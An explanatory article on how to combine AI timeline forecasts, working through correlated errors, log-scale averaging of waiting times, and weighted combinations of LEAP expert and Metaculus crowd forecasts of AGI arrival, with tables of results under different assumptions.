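On the 64 yes-or-no AI questions that Metaculus scored in 2023, the weighted and extremized forecast beat the ordinary crowd forecast by an average of 0.025. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in the score differences, that lead is two standard errors if the questions are independent, but only one if the differences have a correlation of 0.05.

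This correlation is between differences in score, so a surprise that hurts both methods equally doesn't add to it. But one method often gives higher probabilities of rapid AI progress than the other, and then a strong new model will improve its relative score on mathematics, programming and computer use questions all at once.

Results that depend on the same model release are more correlated than results from different releases. Suppose 400 questions come from 40 releases, with ten questions each. If the correlation is 0.3 within a release and zero between releases, the effective number of questions is $400/(1+9 \times 0.3)$, or 108. Raising it above 133 would require new releases, no matter how many questions were added about the original 40.

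An analyst can average the score differences within each model release and count each release as one observation, so that forecasts tied to the same release aren't treated as independent. When several companies release models built on the same advance in the same month, the month may be a better unit. Most AI forecasting records would then contain a few dozen observations at best. That is enough to identify a very bad set of weights, but analysts have to choose between reasonable ones mainly from tests in other fields.

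## A worked combination of current AI timeline forecasts

People who combine AI timelines have had to choose their weights without a decisive test. For its literature review, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each forecast and averaged their answers. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the review's Metaculus forecast dates from October 2022.

### Earlier combinations

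Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or transformative AI, five from explicit models and five from the overall judgment of a person or group. Epoch fitted a gamma curve to each, then combined the model-based forecasts with a weighted average of probabilities and the judgment-based forecasts with a weighted geometric mean of odds. It used two rules because a model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right, while a person's forecast already reflects many considerations.

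| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Five judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The staff disagreed most about a model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power AI needs through comparisons with brains and evolution. One person gave this model 14% of the weight and another gave it 83%. The models' combined chance of AGI by 2050 would be about 16% using only the first person's weights and about 41% using only the second person's. Epoch AI warns that the result depends on the weights, and even more on the aggregation method.

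The calculation has no term for correlation, although the forecasts share evidence. Cotra derived her personal forecast, one of the five judgments, from an updated version of her model. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also drew on several of the models for his forecast. Keeping models and judgments apart avoided counting this evidence twice in one average. The weights within the judgment group sum to one, so the combined forecast was too cautious if the forecasters had partly separate evidence.

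The judgment with the most weight, 40%, combined the answers of eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records. Epoch AI recalculated the team's forecast by fitting a curve to each member's answers and taking the geometric mean of their odds. This gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median of 2043, slightly different from the team's own figures. Taking the geometric mean treats the members as if they all had the same evidence, which is a reasonable approximation for people who work together.

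The AGI Timelines Dashboard website combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. If the errors of any two of these sources had a correlation of 0.7, the starting value suggested earlier for AI sources, the three together would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent sources.

A more recent example combines methods instead of forecasters. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each chose weights for three methods of predicting when an automated coder would arrive. The methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. But the forecasters' 80% ranges differed widely, with Kokotajlo's running from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Within three months, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress had surprised them all, so the agreement between methods had done little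 to protect against a common error.

### LEAP and Metaculus in logarithms

The example below combines two forecasts. The forecast that LEAP's experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 works out to a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. In mid-2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus together forecast a 25% chance of general AI by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036.

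Errors in such forecasts tend to grow with the distance to the milestone, so averaging the logarithms of the waiting times works better than averaging the dates. An error of 0.69 in natural logarithms means the true wait was half or twice the forecast, and an error of 1.0 means it differed by a factor of 2.7. With logarithms, the combined forecast also has no probability on dates before the starting point.

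The example counts years from July 1, 2026, close to when both forecasts were made. It treats dates given only as a year as the middle of that year, so LEAP's three dates are 13, 24 and 39 years away. A normal curve on the log scale with a median of 30.5 years fits them well. This curve gives an 81% chance of AGI before 2100, nearly the same as the panel's 80%, although the fit did not use that figure separately.

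| | LEAP experts | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 30.5 years | 4.35 years |
| Logarithm of the median wait | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Spread of the forecast, in logs | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Typical error, in logs (assumption) | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The assumed error for Metaculus is the spread implied by its quartiles. This would be correct if Metaculus were calibrated on AGI, but nobody knows whether it is.

The crowd's past revisions at least suggest that a smaller error would be hard to defend. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) was April 2030 in early 2025 and October 2033 by October 2025. It then returned to 2030 within a year. Measured from July 2026, the last two medians differ by a factor of 1.7, or 0.5 in logs. The crowd therefore revised its forecast by more than a third of the assumed error in about nine months, without the milestone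 arriving.

For LEAP, the spread of 1.0 is too small because it leaves out most of the disagreement between experts, which made up about half of the variation in the waves that Murphy and colleagues analyzed. If the same share applies to AGI, the variance should be about twice as large, which gives the assumed error of 1.4. This adjustment is rough because disagreement is not the same as error, but LEAP's record gives no reason to assume a smaller error. Its experts' median forecast was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in about twelve years, and AI solved one after about a year. That is an error of 2.5 in logs, or 1.8 times the assumed typical error.

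### The combination at three correlations

At an assumed correlation of 0.5, the covariance is $0.5 \times 1.4 \times 1.3 = 0.91$, and the minimum-variance weight on Metaculus is

$$w = \frac{1.4^2 - 0.91}{1.4^2 + 1.3^2 - 2 \times 0.91} = \frac{1.05}{1.83} = 0.57$$

LEAP gets the other 0.43 of the weight. The combined logarithm is $0.57 \times 1.47 + 0.43 \times 3.42$, or 2.30, so the median wait is 10.0 years and the median date is mid-2036. The combined typical error is 1.17. Dividing and multiplying the median wait by $e^{1.28 \times 1.17}$, or about 4.5, gives an 80% range of 2.2 to 44 years, or 2028 to 2070.

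If the errors are independent, the median is 2037 and the range is 2029 to 2062. At a correlation of 0.8, the median is 2034 and the range is 2028 to 2067. The median moves earlier because the higher correlation shifts weight to Metaculus, whose assumed error is slightly smaller (1.3 versus 1.4). That difference is well within the uncertainty of both assumptions, so the shift of under three years is not evidence that correlation makes AGI closer.

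Using logarithms has a larger effect than changing the correlation. If a forecaster applied the weights for a correlation of 0.5 directly to the two median dates, the combined date would be about 2042 instead of 2036. Averaging logs gives a geometric mean of the waits, which is closer to the shorter wait than an arithmetic mean would be. Ignoring LEAP's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 has a much smaller effect. It would change LEAP's median to 2050, but with the same assumed errors the combined median would move only from 2036 to 2035.

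### Is a sevenfold gap plausible?

LEAP's median wait is seven times as long as Metaculus's, a gap of 1.95 in logs. If the two forecast the same milestone, the gap we should expect depends on the assumed size and correlation of their errors. At a correlation of zero, the difference between their errors has a typical size of 1.91, so the actual gap is unremarkable. At 0.5 the typical size falls to 1.35, and a gap this large or larger would occur about 15% of the time. At 0.8 it falls to 0.86, and such a gap would occur about 2% of the time.

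If two sources have strongly correlated errors of about the same size, their dates should be similar. The LEAP and Metaculus dates are far enough apart that a correlation of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with the other assumptions. Even at a correlation of 0.7, the chance of a gap this large is only about 6%.

One remedy is to assume larger errors. At a correlation of 0.8, multiplying both errors by 2.3 would make the actual gap typical. The weights and the median would stay the same, but the 80% range would be too wide to be useful, running from September 2026, which has already passed, to about 2350.

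The gap between the two forecasts is better explained by their different questions. Metaculus's four-part test includes a robotics requirement and at least 90% average accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU, while LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could pass a fixed list of tests long before it could do every such job, although the robotics requirement could delay the Metaculus date.

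Two comparisons suggest how much a definition can matter. Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI had about 1,800 forecasters and a median of September 2027. The wait for general AI was 3.7 times as long, even though many of the same people probably answered both questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, the waits for HLMI and FAOL differed by a factor of 3.9. In logs, these differences are 1.3 and 1.35, about two-thirds of the gap between LEAP and Metaculus.

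The example therefore assumes that a mismatch in definitions adds a separate typical error of 1.3 to whichever source does not match the forecaster's question. If the question uses LEAP's definition of AGI, Metaculus's variance rises from 1.69 to 3.38. LEAP's variance rises by the same amount instead if the question uses Metaculus's four-part test. With this error included, the gap is only 1.25 times its typical size even at a correlation of 0.8.

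A forecaster who was sure LEAP's milestone would come later could lengthen the Metaculus wait before combining it with LEAP's. The example doesn't make this correction because the robotics test and the breadth of LEAP's definition have opposite effects on which milestone would come first, and nobody has measured the net effect.

### Dates that are too late, and two simpler rules

A shared bias multiplies both waits by the same factor, so it can't explain the gap between the sources, but it can change the combined date a great deal. Todd found that most recent AI forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, although Epoch AI found only small errors on most benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey.

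The bias version of the example assumes that both sources overestimate the wait by a factor of 2. This factor is itself uncertain by about a factor of 2, so no bias and a fourfold bias are each about one standard deviation away. The assumed factor is well below LEAP's twelvefold miss on the Millennium Prize problem because early arrivals are overrepresented among resolved milestones. The correction halves the median wait and adds $0.69^2$, or 0.48, to the combined variance.

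The size of the correction is close to a guess. At a correlation of 0.5, a factor of 1.5 would give a median of 2033, and a factor of 3 would give 2029. The right correction may also be smaller now than when the errors occurred, because Metaculus forecasters could see AI's rapid progress on mathematics before mid-2026 and had already moved their median earlier. If they had learned from their mistakes, doubling the speed again would overcorrect.

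Linear pooling and the geometric mean of odds avoid the assumptions about error variances and correlation, but they still need weights. They are easiest to apply to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. LEAP's fitted curve gives a 12% probability of arrival by the end of 2035, and Metaculus's gives 72%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives a probability of 42%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 38%.

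The choice between the two rules matters more for an early date. The curves give probabilities of about 3% and 51% by the end of 2030, which combine to 27% under the linear pool and 15% under the geometric mean of odds. LEAP's 3% is extrapolated, because it falls below the lowest probability in its published forecast, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to it.

Both rules nevertheless have the same median, 2039. With two equally weighted sources, each rule gives 50% on the date when the sources' probabilities add up to 100%. In 2039, LEAP's probability is about 20% and Metaculus's is about 80%. Reporting only the median would hide a large difference in the rules' ranges, since the linear pool gives more probability to Metaculus's early dates and LEAP's late ones.

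### Results under different assumptions

The first two rows below and the two pooling rules use the sources' own spreads. The other rows use assumed errors of 1.4 for LEAP and 1.3 for Metaculus unless noted. The correlations, the definition error and the bias are also assumptions.

| Version | Weight on LEAP | Median | 80% range | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP alone | 100% | 2057 | 2034–2137 | 12% |
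| Metaculus alone | 0% | 2030 | 2027–2050 | 72% |
| ρ = 0 | 46% | 2037 | 2029–2062 | 45% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 43% | 2036 | 2028–2070 | 48% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 32% | 2034 | 2028–2067 | 55% |
| Twofold shared bias, ρ = 0 | 46% | 2031 | 2027–2050 | 69% |
| Twofold shared bias, ρ = 0.5 | 43% | 2031 | 2027–2054 | 68% |
| Twofold shared bias, ρ = 0.8 | 32% | 2030 | 2027–2052 | 72% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 2039 | 2027–2101 | 42% |
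| Geometric mean of odds | 50% | 2039 | 2030–2079 | 38% |
| LEAP error of 1.0, ρ = 0.5 | 75% | 2045 | 2032–2090 | 24% |
| October 2025 Metaculus median, ρ = 0.5 | 43% | 2039 | 2029–2086 | 38% |
| Target is LEAP's AGI, ρ = 0.5 | 70% | 2043 | 2029–2114 | 32% |
| Target is Metaculus's test, ρ = 0.5 | 22% | 2033 | 2027–2059 | 61% |
| Target is LEAP's AGI, twofold shared bias, ρ = 0.5 | 70% | 2035 | 2027–2081 | 53% |

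The choice of target question affects the answer most. Switching from Metaculus's test to LEAP's definition of AGI delays the median by ten years and cuts the chance by the end of 2035 from 61% to 32%, even though both rows use the same source forecasts. A forecast of 2036 that names no milestone is a compromise between the two questions.

Next, lowering LEAP's assumed error from 1.4 to 1.0, which takes the panel's published range at face value, moves the median almost nine years later and halves the chance by the end of 2035. The twofold bias has the next-largest effect, moving the median five years earlier.

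Correlation has less effect on the median here because the two assumed errors are nearly equal. If LEAP's error were 1.0, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 would give Metaculus a weight of −7% and move the combined median from 2045 to 2061, later than either source's own median. Assuming a high correlation therefore requires особого care when the assumed errors are unequal.

The last row applies both the definition allowance and the bias correction. Its median of 2035 is close to the simplest version's 2036 at the same correlation, but only because the two adjustments happen to offset each other. The two versions' ranges are quite different, and with a bias factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the last row's median would be 2037.

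None of these rows reflects news since mid-2026. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast gives only a 5% chance of arrival before 2028, or 19% with the twofold bias correction. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave 35% to 65% for the automation of all white-collar work, a milestone similar to LEAP's AGI.

Adding their forecast as a third independent source would overweight METR's estimate once LEAP and Metaculus forecasters have also responded to it. It would be better to replace the LEAP and Metaculus readings with new ones and rerun the calculation.
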